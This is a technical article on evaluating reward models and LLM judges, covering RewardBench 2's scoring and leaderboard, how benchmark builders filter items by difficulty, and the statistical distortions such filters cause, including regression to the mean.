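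Exact match covers the whole order, including whether the fourth-best response scores above the fifth. The order of the lower responses makes no difference when a system keeps only the best one, but it can matter in RLHF, where the scores of mediocre and poor responses also affect training. RewardBench 2 doesn't rank its three rejected responses, so it can't test whether a reward model orders them correctly.

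### The Ties score

For the Ties questions, which have several correct answers, the leaderboard's documentation on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, describes the score as a weighted combination of two tests. The first is whether every correct answer scores above every incorrect one. With $C$ for the correct answers and $W$ for the wrong ones, this means

$$\min_{C} r>\max_{W} r.$$

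The second test compares two gaps. The gap between correct and incorrect answers should be larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers:

$$\min_{C} r-\max_{W} r\;>\;\max_{C} r-\min_{C} r.$$

Suppose a reward model scores answers to "Name a color of the rainbow" as follows: red 4.0, green 3.6, violet 3.1, brown 2.4 and pink 1.0. It passes the first test because violet scores higher than brown. It fails the second because the gap between violet and brown is 0.7, smaller than the 0.9 gap between red and violet. If brown scored 1.5, the gap between violet and brown would be 1.6 and the model would pass both tests.

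Malik and colleagues explain the margin test by how score gaps affect RLHF. Under the original scores, a policy gains more by switching from violet to red than from brown to violet. Training could then push it more strongly toward always answering "red" than toward answering correctly. The test compares only the gaps between scores, so adding a constant to all the scores or doubling them does not change the result.

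Chance is far below 25% on Ties. A random ordering of three correct and two incorrect answers passes the first test one time in ten, and longer lists pass less often. Small reward models do badly on Ties. Liu and colleagues' smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores 34.0%, while the 8-billion-parameter model from the same Qwen3 family scores 72.9%. The gap is smaller on Focus, where the two models score 79.4% and 96.4%.

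### Two ways to test an LLM judge

An LLM judge does not automatically produce a score for each response, so Malik and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt. In the ranking mode, the judge receives all four responses at once and selects the best. In the rating mode, it rates each response separately with a whole number from 1 to 10, and the item counts as correct if the chosen response has the highest rating.

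Ratings often tie, because judges tend to use only a few of the ten numbers. If the chosen response ties for the top rating, the judge gets 0.5 points for a two-way tie, 0.33 for a three-way tie and 0.25 for a four-way tie. This equals the average score from picking at random among the tied responses. A judge that rated every response 7 would score 25%, the same as chance.

The benchmark's code uses ranking by default, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. But Ties always uses ratings, because one question can have more than 20 responses.

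The order of the responses can affect a judge in ranking mode. A judge that always named the first response would get a perfect score if the chosen response always came first. *VERA* (2026), which tests a method for adapting judges, deals with this by showing each item in four rotated orders, so that each response appears once in every position, and averaging the results. Its judges also pick a single answer on Ties, which leaves no margin to measure, and its results table carries a warning that its Ties scores and overall averages are not comparable with the published ones. Malik and colleagues report whichever mode gave the better result for each judge, because nobody has settled on the best way to prompt a judge and they wanted to give each one its best chance. This gives judges a small advantage over reward models, which get only one attempt. If the two modes were equally good and their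 random errors were independent, the better result would be too high by about 0.56 standard errors on average. That is around 0.6 points for a typical overall score, and less in practice because both modes use the same prompts. Safety filters at some companies may also have blocked a few of the Safety requests, which would count against the judges.

### Sampling error

The prompts in a domain are a sample of all the prompts its builders might have used, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. For accuracy $p$ on $n$ prompts, the standard error is

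$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Many good reward models score around 40% on Precise Instruction Following, which has 160 prompts. At that score, the standard error is 3.9 points and the 95% interval runs from about 32% to 48%. For a model that scores 98.4% on the 495 Focus prompts, the standard error is 0.6 points.

The overall RewardBench 2 score is an unweighted average of the six domains, so Precise Instruction Following and Focus count equally despite their different sizes. One Precise Instruction Following prompt changes the overall score by 0.10 points, and one Focus prompt changes it by 0.03. Equal weighting makes sense because the size of a domain partly reflects how easily the builders could produce items for it, which has little to do with how important the skill is. However, it also makes the average noisier.

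Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has an overall score of 84.1%. The standard error of this average is about 1.1 points if Ties is treated as an ordinary accuracy. The three small domains, Precise Instruction Following, Math and Ties, contain 24% of the prompts but contribute about 91% of the variance. Weighting every prompt equally would raise the model's score to 88.7%, mostly because it scores highest on the large Focus and Safety domains.

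A comparison between two models can be more precise than these figures suggest, because both answer the same prompts. Prompts that both get right or both get wrong do not affect the difference. If only the first model is right on $b$ of the $n$ prompts and only the second is right on $c$, the difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, with standard error

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

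Suppose one model leads another by ten prompts out of 160, or 6.3 points. If $b=12$ and $c=2$, the standard error is 2.3 points, and the lead is probably real. If $b=40$ and $c=30$, the lead is the same but the standard error is 5.2 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

Calculating $b$ and $c$ requires results for individual items, not just published averages. Stanford University hosts these results for the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, covering 1,824 items and 188 models or other test subjects. Each result is 0, 0.25, 0.33, 0.5 or 1. The fractions represent ties and make up about 2% of the entries. The data show which items two models disagree on, but not how many of the three rejected responses beat the chosen one, which is needed to calculate pairwise accuracy.

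### Leading scores as of December 2026

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B ranks first in the table that Malik and colleagues published, with 84.1%. In July 2025, Liu and colleagues, who developed the model, reported 86.5% for an experimental version. They trained that version on additional preference pairs whose labels they had judged wrong and reversed. The 86.5% appears to be the highest published average over all six domains.

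The closest competitors are LLM judges that use written criteria. *Open Rubric System* (February 2026) describes a judge that writes criteria suited to the responses it is comparing. The judge averages 85.7% with the language model gpt-oss-120b and 85.6% with DeepSeek-V3.1.

| System | Source | Average | Factuality | Precise IF | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
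| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | Liu and colleagues, July 2025 | 86.5 | 87.9 | 67.8 | 83.1 | 97.3 | 99.2 | 83.9 |
| OpenRS with gpt-oss-120b | *Open Rubric System*, February 2026 | 85.7 | 96.0 | 54.0 | 91.8 | 94.8 | 77.7 | 99.9 |
| OpenRS with DeepSeek-V3.1 | *Open Rubric System*, February 2026 | 85.6 | 92.6 | 56.6 | 93.5 | 81.8 | 90.0 | 99.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Malik and colleagues, 2025 | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
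| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b (judge) | Malik and colleagues, 2025 | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | Malik and colleagues, 2025 | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |

The standard errors are about a point, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The averages also hide large differences between domains. Gemini 2.5 Pro and both OpenRS judges are well ahead of the Skywork models on Math, perhaps because a judge can work through a problem before it answers. The Skywork models are ahead on Focus, where the experimental version gets about four of the 495 items wrong. Precise Instruction Following has the most room for improvement.

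The averages also depend heavily on the Ties domain. Without it, the experimental Skywork model averages 87.1%, the ordinary one 84.7%, and both OpenRS judges about 82.9%. OpenRS compares responses in pairs, so it does not directly produce the individual scores that the margin test needs. Its near-perfect Ties results may therefore not measure quite the same thing as a reward model's results.

Later work has not clearly beaten these results. In the comparison in *Skill-RM* (June 2026), the 84.1% model is still the best trained reward model and second overall. In the same month, Yue, Wu and colleagues reported 86.8% in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) for a judge built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but this average leaves out Ties. They used 100 prompts from each domain to develop the judge's written instructions and tested it on the rest. On Precise Instruction Following, the judge's 76.1% is higher than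 any figure in the table, but it comes from only 60 prompts and has a standard error of about 5.5 points. Without the instructions, the same language model scored 45.0% in that domain. The commercial judges in the table date from 2025, and the best current language models would probably do better.

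## How prompts are filtered by difficulty

The best reward models get more than 98% of RewardBench 2's Focus items right, so most of those 495 items no longer help distinguish between them. Some other benchmarks use a difficulty filter to remove such items in advance. The filter runs one or more existing models, called filter models, on the candidate items and keeps or removes each item based on whether those models get it right.

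One argument for this is cost. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 LLM judges on 1,019 recorded runs of computer-using agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer or phone. Each judge had to say whether the agent had completed its task in each run. At list prices, judging every run costs about $45 with GPT-5.5 and $2 with Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.5 gets 89.5% right and Gemini 3 Flash 87.0%, a difference of about 25 runs.

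The benchmark includes a hard subset of 284 runs, OSReward-Hard. GPT-5.5 judges 67.3% of them correctly and Gemini 3 Flash 57.0%, a difference of 29 runs. Both judges must therefore be right on about 98% of the other 735 runs, where Gemini 3 Flash is slightly ahead. Someone choosing between the two could have learned as much from the hard subset alone, at roughly a quarter of the cost.

Leaving out easy items loses almost no precision, because items that both models get right do not affect the difference between them. The lead counted in items stays the same, and its standard error hardly changes. A ten-point lead on a hard subset is therefore not necessarily stronger evidence than a two- or three-point lead on the full set. The one remaining use of easy items is to reveal when a new model fails at something its predecessors could do.

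### Four rules

Benchmark builders use four filtering rules that are easy to confuse. In this invented example, three filter models (A, B and C) each judge the same four chosen-rejected pairs.

| Pair | A | B | C | Discard what A gets right | Discard what A gets wrong | Keep the middle band | Keep what all three miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | – | kept | – | – |
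| 2 | right | right | wrong | – | kept | kept | – |
| 3 | wrong | right | wrong | kept | – | kept | – |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | kept | – | – | kept |

Discarding the prompts that a model gets right makes the test harder, at least for that model. Some builders instead discard the prompts it gets wrong, even though this makes the test easier for it. They may suspect that a label is wrong when a strong model disagrees with it, as Malik and colleagues did when they used Claude to check the Factuality items in RewardBench 2. Or they may need correct answers to build on, and so keep only the prompts that a model has solved.

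The middle band drops pairs that all the filter models get right or all get wrong, on the theory that such pairs don't distinguish between models. Frick and colleagues use this type of rule in PPE, where they set limits on the share of correct responses. The strictest way to make a test hard is to keep only the pairs that all three models get wrong. This keeps pair 4, which the middle band drops.

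The effect of each rule also depends on the task given to the filter models. Some builders have them judge responses, which is what the benchmark will test, while others have them answer the prompts.

### Filters that test judging

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) used the strictest filtering rule. It tests vision-language models, which take images as well as text, as judges of responses to questions about pictures. The models it tested are now old, but the procedure is a clear example. The candidate pairs came from five existing preference datasets, two covering general requests and three covering hallucination, where a response describes something not in the picture.

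Li and colleagues filtered the pairs with four small vision-language models of about 7 billion parameters each: LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL. Each model judged every pair three times, with the two responses in random order, and the majority vote counted as its answer. The filter kept a pair only if all four models got it wrong, which left 3,785 pairs.

People then checked these pairs and kept 932, about a quarter. They removed pairs with wrong labels, poor images or questions that needed specialist knowledge, and pairs in which both responses were wrong or differed only in style. Li and colleagues added 318 pairs on mathematics and academic subjects that had not gone through the filter, for a total of 1,250.

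They deliberately used several small models as filters instead of the best models of the time. They expected that a pair which all the small models misjudge would expose a weakness that larger models share. A benchmark made of the best models' current failures might soon be out of date, and a single model's failures might be peculiar to that model.

This rule favors a particular kind of difficulty. Suppose that each filter model misjudges a pair with probability $m$ on any one vote, and that all votes are independent. A majority of three votes is then wrong with probability $m^3+3m^2(1-m)$, and the pair stays in only if this happens for all four models:

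$$P(\text{kept})=\big(m^3+3m^2(1-m)\big)^4.$$

| Chance of a wrong vote | Chance that the pair stays in |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 70% | 38% |
| 90% | 89% |

When a pair is so hard that the filter models guess, each vote has a 50% chance of being wrong, and the filter usually drops the pair. It usually keeps a pair that misleads the models, perhaps because the wrong response is more detailed or more confident. Votes from similar models are not fully independent, and the more their errors coincide, the more guessed pairs the filter keeps. Still, it mostly selects pairs on which the models do worse than chance.

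*Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts of medium difficulty. It tests whether a model can pick the better of two proposed next steps for an agent, for example on a website, in a household simulation or in a travel plan. Ten models wrote the steps. Men and colleagues skipped queries on which the responses were all correct or all incorrect. For each remaining query, they drew ten pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect step.

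Three small models, Pixtral-12B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and InternVL2-8B, then judged each of the ten pairs in both orders. Men and colleagues used the models' accuracy to sort the pairs into easy, medium and hard, and selected mainly medium pairs. Three graduate students removed pairs with wrong labels. The two rounds together reduced 1,443 entries to 1,136.

Men and colleagues could adjust the difficulty without dropping any query, because the models chose among ten pairs for the same query. Filtering out whole prompts has a larger effect on which subjects the benchmark covers.

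### Filters that test answering

In *VLRMBench*, Ruan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) started with 16,550 questions about images from eight datasets and filtered them twice using Qwen2-VL-7B. The model first tried to answer each question without the image, and they discarded the ones it got right because a question about an image should require the image. It then tried the remaining questions with the image, and they discarded the ones it got right as too easy. This left 6,715 questions.

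A much larger model, QVQ-72B-preview, then wrote a solution to each remaining question, and Ruan and colleagues discarded the questions it got wrong. They needed correct solutions because most of the benchmark's tasks start from a sound chain of reasoning, into which GPT-4o inserts a mistake for the tested model to find. After GPT-4o had divided the solutions into steps, 3,335 questions remained. Ruan and colleagues cut these to 1,000 by limiting length, balancing the question types and reviewing the questions manually. They then made 12,634 test questions from the 1,000.

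The remaining questions are too hard for a 7-billion-parameter model but not for a 72-billion-parameter one. The second rule probably also removed some questions with wrong answer keys that the first rule had kept. If a small model answers such a question correctly, it is marked wrong, so the first rule keeps the question. QVQ-72B-preview would probably be marked wrong too, and the second rule would then drop the question.

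This filtering does not guarantee that the finished items are hard to judge. Qwen2-VL-7B failed to answer the questions, but the benchmark tests whether a model can find a mistake that GPT-4o later inserted into the solution, and that mistake may be obvious even when the question is difficult. The benchmark is demanding (GPT-4o averages 66.3% on its two yes-or-no tasks), but without scores for an unfiltered version it is hard to say how much of the difficulty comes from the filter.

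*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole response. It contains medical reasoning in which language models have inserted errors and physicians have checked the labels. To select questions, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4o mini answer each of about 226,000 questions eight times, and kept those it got right at most four times. They deliberately included questions it never got right, since these may be the most demanding clinical cases.

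Eight attempts give only a rough measure of difficulty. A question that GPT-4o mini answers correctly 60% of the time should be removed, but it has a 41% chance of being kept because the model happens to get four or fewer attempts right. A question the model answers correctly 40% of the time has a 17% chance of being removed.

Zheng and colleagues then made a Hard Subset of 700 questions from the 6,500 in the finished test set. A question qualified only if GPT-4o mini had failed the original question all eight times, each wrong step contained only one type of error, and the planted error left the final answer unchanged. They chose the 700 qualifying questions whose errors had the lowest severity scores.

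The subset was only slightly harder than the full test. Eight of nine leading models scored lower on it, by 1.5 points on average. The score averages two measures, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognizing correct ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 3.5 points and GPT-5.4 lost 2.6, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2's score did not change. Zheng and colleagues describe the subset as "not a uniformly harder split".

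### Whether difficulty carries over to other models

A difficulty filter is only useful if items that are hard for the filter models are also hard for other models. Men and colleagues tested this on pairs that their three small models had sorted into easy, medium and hard groups. They averaged other models' accuracy on each group and found that it was lower on the harder groups.

VL-RewardBench gives more detail because two of its categories were filtered and one was not. None of the judges in this table was a filter model. Guessing would score 50%.

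| Judge | General (filtered) | Hallucination (filtered) | Reasoning (not filtered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 35.6 | 25.9 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 38.1 | 32.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.7 | 34.5 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 42.6 | 57.3 | 61.7 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.8 | 72.5 | 64.2 |

The first three judges score well below chance on both filtered categories, so they share many of the small models' mistakes. Even Qwen2-VL-72B, which has ten times as many parameters as the Qwen2-VL filter model, picks the wrong response in two-thirds of the hallucination pairs. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro avoid many of these mistakes on hallucination but hardly do better than guessing on general requests.

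The categories differ in subject, so the table alone can't show that the filter caused the low scores. Li and colleagues therefore tested judges on randomly chosen pairs with the same mix of tasks. The Gemini models scored above 95% on those pairs, but on the benchmark itself Gemini 1.5 Pro gets 67.2% of all pairs right and Gemini 1.5 Flash 57.6%. A drop that large is strong evidence that pairs that were hard for the models used in filtering are also hard for other models, at least those from the same period.

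The small effect in MedPRMBench is weak counterevidence, because all of its questions had already passed a difficulty filter, so its Hard Subset only separates very hard questions from hard ones. The filter also measured whether GPT-4o mini could answer a question, not whether it could find the error. The most likely explanation for the small effect is that these are different skills, but the subset had other conditions too, so the filter's contribution can't be isolated.

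No single scale of difficulty fits every model. One part of Agent-RewardBench tests whether a judge prefers a safe step when a web page shows a malicious pop-up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among the best judges on the benchmark's perception and planning tasks, prefers the safe step only 15.0% of the time. The much smaller Phi-3.5-vision does so 49.0% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. If difficulty is measured with a small model that guesses, such pairs can look moderately difficult even though they strongly mislead a better model.

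Examples that people find hard to label can also be hard for models. Sun and colleagues built OSReward-Hard using human disagreement rather than a filter model. Three people had labelled each run independently, and the candidates for the hard subset were mostly runs on which they disagreed. Senior reviewers re-examined 373 candidates, corrected 18 wrong labels, and kept 284 runs. All 27 judge models scored 20 to 43 points lower on these runs than on the full benchmark.

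### Changes in the mix of labels

Part of that drop comes from a higher share of failures rather than from harder runs. The full set has 43% successes and 57% failures, while OSReward-Hard has 30% successes and 70% failures. Sun and colleagues deliberately raised the share of failures to expose judges that believe an agent's false claim to have finished.

Plain accuracy is misleading on the hard subset. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, is correct on 198 of 284 runs, or 69.7%. The subset contains 198 failures, so a judge that always answers "fail" would get the same score.

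Balanced accuracy solves this problem. It is the average of two shares, the successes that the judge accepts and the failures that it catches:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{successes accepted}}{\text{all successes}}+\frac{\text{failures caught}}{\text{all failures}}\right).$$

A judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%, whatever the mix.

| Judge | Accuracy, full set | Accuracy, hard subset | Successes accepted, hard subset | Failures caught, hard subset | Balanced accuracy, hard subset |
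|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7 | 69.7 | 69.8 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7 | 59.2 | 90.7 | 45.5 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9 | 63.0 | 30.2 | 77.3 | 53.8 |
| Always "fail" | 56.8 | 69.7 | 0 | 100 | 50.0 |

GPT-5.2 beats Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the hard subset by almost four points in plain accuracy, but trails it by 14 points in balanced accuracy, where it scores not far above a judge that ignores its input. GPT-5.2 is strict and rejects most of the real successes, which barely lowers plain accuracy when successes are rare.

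If the hard subset had the full set's mix of labels and each judge kept its two shares from the table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would score 65.0% and GPT-5.2 57.0%. The change in the mix therefore lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by about six points and raised GPT-5.2's by about six, which reversed their order. The runs in the hard subset are still much harder than average, as Claude Opus 4.8's balanced accuracy falls from 90.0% on the full set to 69.7% on the subset.

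The shift in OSReward-Hard was intentional, but a filter model can cause a larger one by accident. On the full set, GPT-4o accepts 96.8% of the successes but rejects only 69.0% of the failures, so it misjudges about 14 successes and 179 failures. A benchmark made only of these errors would be 93% failures, and a judge that always answered "fail" would score 93%.

This cannot happen in quite the same way when every item has one chosen response and one or more rejected ones, because the numbers of right and wrong responses are fixed, but filtering can still shift other features. If a filter model favors long responses, the pairs it gets wrong will include many in which the better response is shorter, and a reward model that just scores shorter responses higher would do well on them. Li and colleagues checked for this in VL-RewardBench and found that the length differences between chosen and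 rejected responses centered on zero.

Filtering can also change the mix of subjects. Men and colleagues ended with 149 pairs from 180 travel-planning queries, but 82 pairs from 186 queries about safety in household tasks. To limit the effect on the overall score, they average the scenarios within each of three areas (perception, planning and safety) and then average the three areas, so a scenario does not lose weight when the filter removes more of its items.

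## Why removing a baseline's misses changes the comparison

A filter can also distort a comparison between two models when one of them was the filter model. Simple arithmetic gives the size of the distortion.

Suppose a team compares its new reward model with the baseline on 1,000 prompts. Each model gets each prompt right or wrong.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
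| Baseline right | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| Baseline wrong | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

The new model's accuracy is 75% and the baseline's is 70%. The difference comes entirely from the 250 prompts that only one model gets right, 150 for the new model and 100 for the baseline.

Now the team discards the 300 prompts that the baseline gets wrong, perhaps because it suspects bad labels. On the remaining 700 prompts, the baseline scores 100% and the new model scores 600/700, or 85.7%. The new model led by 5 points before the filter and now trails by about 14, because the filter removed all 150 prompts that only the new model got right and none of the 100 that only the baseline got right.

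If the team instead keeps only the baseline's misses to make the test hard, the baseline scores 0% and the new model scores 150/300, or 50%.

### The general formulas

Of $N$ prompts, let $a$ be the number both models get right, $b$ the number only the baseline gets right, $c$ the number only the new model gets right, and $d$ the number both get wrong.

| Prompts kept | Baseline's score | New model's score | New model's lead |
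|---|---|---|---|
| All | $(a+b)/N$ | $(a+c)/N$ | $(c-b)/N$ |
| Baseline's successes | 1 | $a/(a+b)$ | $-b/(a+b)$ |
| Baseline's misses | 0 | $c/(c+d)$ | $c/(c+d)$ |

Even a perfect reward model can only tie the baseline on items the baseline gets right. On items the baseline misses, its accuracy is 0%, so no model can do worse. A reward model that scored responses at random would get about 25% of best-of-4 items right, so on those misses it would appear to beat the baseline by 25 points.

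Each filtered score also leaves out the new model's results on the other group of prompts. A score of 85.7% on the baseline's successes means the new model gets 600 of those 700 prompts right. It could get all or none of the other 300 right, so its accuracy on the full set could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. If we know only that it scores 50% on the baseline's misses, its full-set accuracy could be anywhere from 15% to 85%. The two scores together give the full-set accuracy if the number of prompts in each group is known. Here, 70% of 85.7% plus 30% of 50% is 75%.

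A milder filter has a smaller effect, but it can still erase the new model's lead. If the team discards a random third of the baseline's misses, it loses about 50 prompts that only the new model gets right and 50 that both get wrong. The models then tie at 77.8%, each with 700 of the remaining 900 prompts right. If the team instead discards half of the baseline's successes to make the test harder, the new model's lead grows from 5 points to 15.

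The effect can be large even when two models have similar accuracy, because they may succeed on different items. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave two versions of a small language model, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. Average accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, from 37.0% to 38.6%, but it improved on 321 questions and declined on 270 by amounts too large to attribute to measurement error. A test made only of questions that Llama 3 got wrong would have captured the gains and missed most of the losses.

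### Models that were not used as filters

Filtering by the baseline's results also changes the scores of other models, depending on how far their errors overlap with the baseline's. Let $p$ be the baseline's accuracy, $t$ the accuracy of a third model, and $j$ the share of prompts that both get right. The third model then scores

$$\frac{j}{p}\ \text{ on the baseline's successes and }\ \frac{t-j}{1-p}\ \text{ on its misses.}$$

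If the two models' errors are unrelated, $j$ equals $pt$ and both scores equal $t$, so the filter makes no difference. The overlap beyond that level is $e=j-pt$. The third model's score is $e/p$ above $t$ on the baseline's successes and $e/(1-p)$ below $t$ on its misses.

The table shows three invented models that each get 75% of the 1,000 prompts right. The baseline still gets 70% right, and the second model is the new model from the example above.

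| Third model | Prompts that it and the baseline both miss | All prompts | Baseline's successes only | Baseline's misses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 75 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Some overlap | 150 | 75.0% | 85.7% | 50.0% |
| Close relative of the baseline | 220 | 75.0% | 95.7% | 26.7% |

All three are equally accurate, but the close relative appears to be the best after one filter and the worst after the other. The shifts are larger on the misses because there are fewer misses.

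Related language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. Agreement was higher for models from the same developer, with the same base architecture or of similar size. Two Llama models, one apparently built on the other, agreed on 97% of such questions. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they had little else in common. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection. This evidence is indirect for reward models, because the paper measured whether models choose the same wrong answer, not whether they fail on the same questions.

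Models that are not closely related also share misses, since some items are hard for nearly everyone. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave 32 LLM judges three language-inference tasks of 1,000 items each. One task asks whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the one people chose most often. All 32 judges were wrong on 38 items in the first task, 8 in the second and 4 in the third. If their errors had been independent, even one such item would have been very unlikely. The researchers point out that differences in difficulty could produce this pattern even if the judges had no common flaw.

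The "unrelated errors" row is therefore an idealization. A filter based on one model's misses will usually lower every other model's score somewhat. The filter distorts the ranking when models differ in how much their errors overlap with the baseline's. A new reward model that shares training data or a base model with the baseline probably has more overlap than its competitors.

### Verdicts that vary from run to run

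So far, we have treated each model as either right or wrong on each prompt. But LLM judges often sample their answers at random, so the same judge can get a prompt right on one run and wrong on the next.

Suppose that the baseline is such a judge. On half of the 1,000 prompts it has a 90% chance of a correct verdict, and on the other half it has a 50% chance, so its average accuracy is 70%. A team runs it once, sorts the prompts by the result, and then runs it again without changing anything. On average, this happens:

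| Chance of a correct verdict | Prompts | Right in run 1 | Of these, right in run 2 | Wrong in run 1 | Of these, right in run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 450 | 405 | 50 | 45 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 125 | 250 | 125 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 530 | 300 | 170 |

On the prompts it got right in the first run, the judge now scores 530/700, or 75.7%. On those it got wrong, it scores 170/300, or 56.7%. Accuracy has therefore fallen from 100% in the first group and risen from 0% in the second, even though the judge is the same.

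Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Some prompts landed among the successes through good luck and others among the misses through bad luck, and the luck does not carry over to the next run. If the chance of a correct verdict has mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ across prompts, the expected scores in the second run are

$$\mu+\frac{v}{\mu}\ \text{ on the former successes and }\ \mu-\frac{v}{1-\mu}\ \text{ on the former misses.}$$

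In the example, $\mu$ is 0.7 and $v$ is 0.04. If the judge had the same 70% chance of getting every prompt right, $v$ would be zero and the judge would score 70% on both groups, because the filter would have sorted the prompts by luck alone. If its chance on each prompt were either 0% or 100%, the second run would repeat the first exactly.

These are the formulas for a third model, with $v$ in place of $e$. The second run is in effect another model with the same accuracy as the baseline and some of the same errors.

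A new model should therefore not be compared with the baseline's score from filtering. If the team kept only the misses and then tested a copy of the baseline under a new name, the copy would seem to lead by 56.7% to 0%. Rerunning the baseline removes this false lead but doesn't make the comparison fair, because the baseline would still score 56.7% while a model with 70% accuracy and unrelated errors would score 70%. This 13-point gap exists because the filter also selected prompts that really are harder for the baseline.

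A model's result on the same question can vary a lot between runs. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) is a set of 200 multiple-choice questions for AI agents that use a scientific simulator. In four runs with the same setup, GPT-5.1 got 42 questions right every time and 40 wrong every time. On the other 118, or 59%, it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. A filter based on a single run would have kept or removed many of those questions largely by chance.

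*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of expert academic knowledge, is an example of regression to the mean after filtering. Its builders tried to remove questions that existing models could answer, yet those models still scored above zero on the finished benchmark. They attribute this to random variation in the models' answers and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

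Cacioli's data on the two Llama versions show a similar pattern. The analysis left out questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong. Llama 3 answered 454 of the remaining questions correctly in at most two of ten attempts. Llama 3.1 did clearly better on 163 of these and clearly worse on none. Of the 187 questions that Llama 3 answered correctly at least eight times, Llama 3.1 did clearly worse on 105 and clearly better on none. Some of this is unavoidable, since scores near 0% can barely fall and scores near 100% can barely rise. Cacioli also found changes that regression to the mean does not explain. For example, Llama 3.1 did worse in physics but better in law, psychology and economics.

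### Reward models with fixed scores

A trained reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, so rerunning it on the examples it got wrong will give 0% accuracy again. Regression to the mean appears only when something changes that could just as easily have been different the first time.

One such thing is the random seed, which affects details like the order of the training examples. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) trained BERT, an early language model, many times on the same task with different seeds. The resulting models had similar accuracy but made different mistakes, possibly because each had learned a different subset of the patterns in the data. Likewise, a reward model retrained with a new seed will probably get some of the old version's misses right. A team that also changed something else in the training could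 wrongly credit that change for the improvement.

The wording of the prompt is another example. A small edit is most likely to change the result when two responses have nearly equal scores. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) found this pattern in six language models that answered questions in French. For each model, the researchers took the questions it had answered correctly and sorted them by the gap in probability between its top two answers. After small edits to the text, the model most often switched to a wrong answer in the quarter of questions with the smallest gaps. A reward model's near-ties are thus similar to the 50% prompts in the example above. The model gives one verdict on each, but slightly different wording could have reversed it.

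LLM judges can be unstable even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove random sampling. Li and colleagues tested 32 judges at this setting and looked at which verdicts changed when the answer options were reordered. Depending on the task, wrong verdicts were 1.6 to 5.4 times as common among the changed verdicts as among all verdicts. Some verdicts may have changed simply because the judge was asked again, and the experiment could not separate this from the effect of the new order. Either way, a judge's misses are less stable than its successes, so a benchmark made of misses will contain many items that the same judge could get right under slightly different conditions.

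### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RewardBench 2

In RewardBench 2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped to filter the Factuality items and was also tested on them. It scored 73.3% in this domain, though one might expect a score close to 100% because the builders discarded items on which it disagreed with GPT-4o's labels.

The paper describes the filtering step in two ways. According to the main text, two language models independently judged whether each response was accurate, and a response got a label only if they agreed. According to the appendix, Claude only checked finished sets of four that GPT-4o had labelled. The appendix is more detailed and probably closer to what happened. Either way, Claude had agreed with the label on every item that remained.

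Malik and colleagues do not explain the gap between this and the 73.3%, so any explanation is an inference. Random variation alone is an unlikely cause. Claude agreed with GPT-4o on around 70% of the sets before the filtering, so its later score is hardly any higher. If random variation were the only cause, the formula for regression to the mean would require Claude to have had nearly the same chance of success, about 70%, on every item. That is hard to believe, because it would mean that almost no items were reliably easy or reliably hard for Claude.

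A difference in the task is more likely. For the filter, Claude had to say which response was the most accurate, whereas its published score is the better of its results in the ranking and rating modes. The better result probably came from the rating mode. No whole number of correct answers out of 450 rounds to Claude's Safety score of 90.3%, and none out of 183 rounds to its Math score of 75.0%. Claude must therefore have received partial credit, which the paper mentions only for tied ratings.

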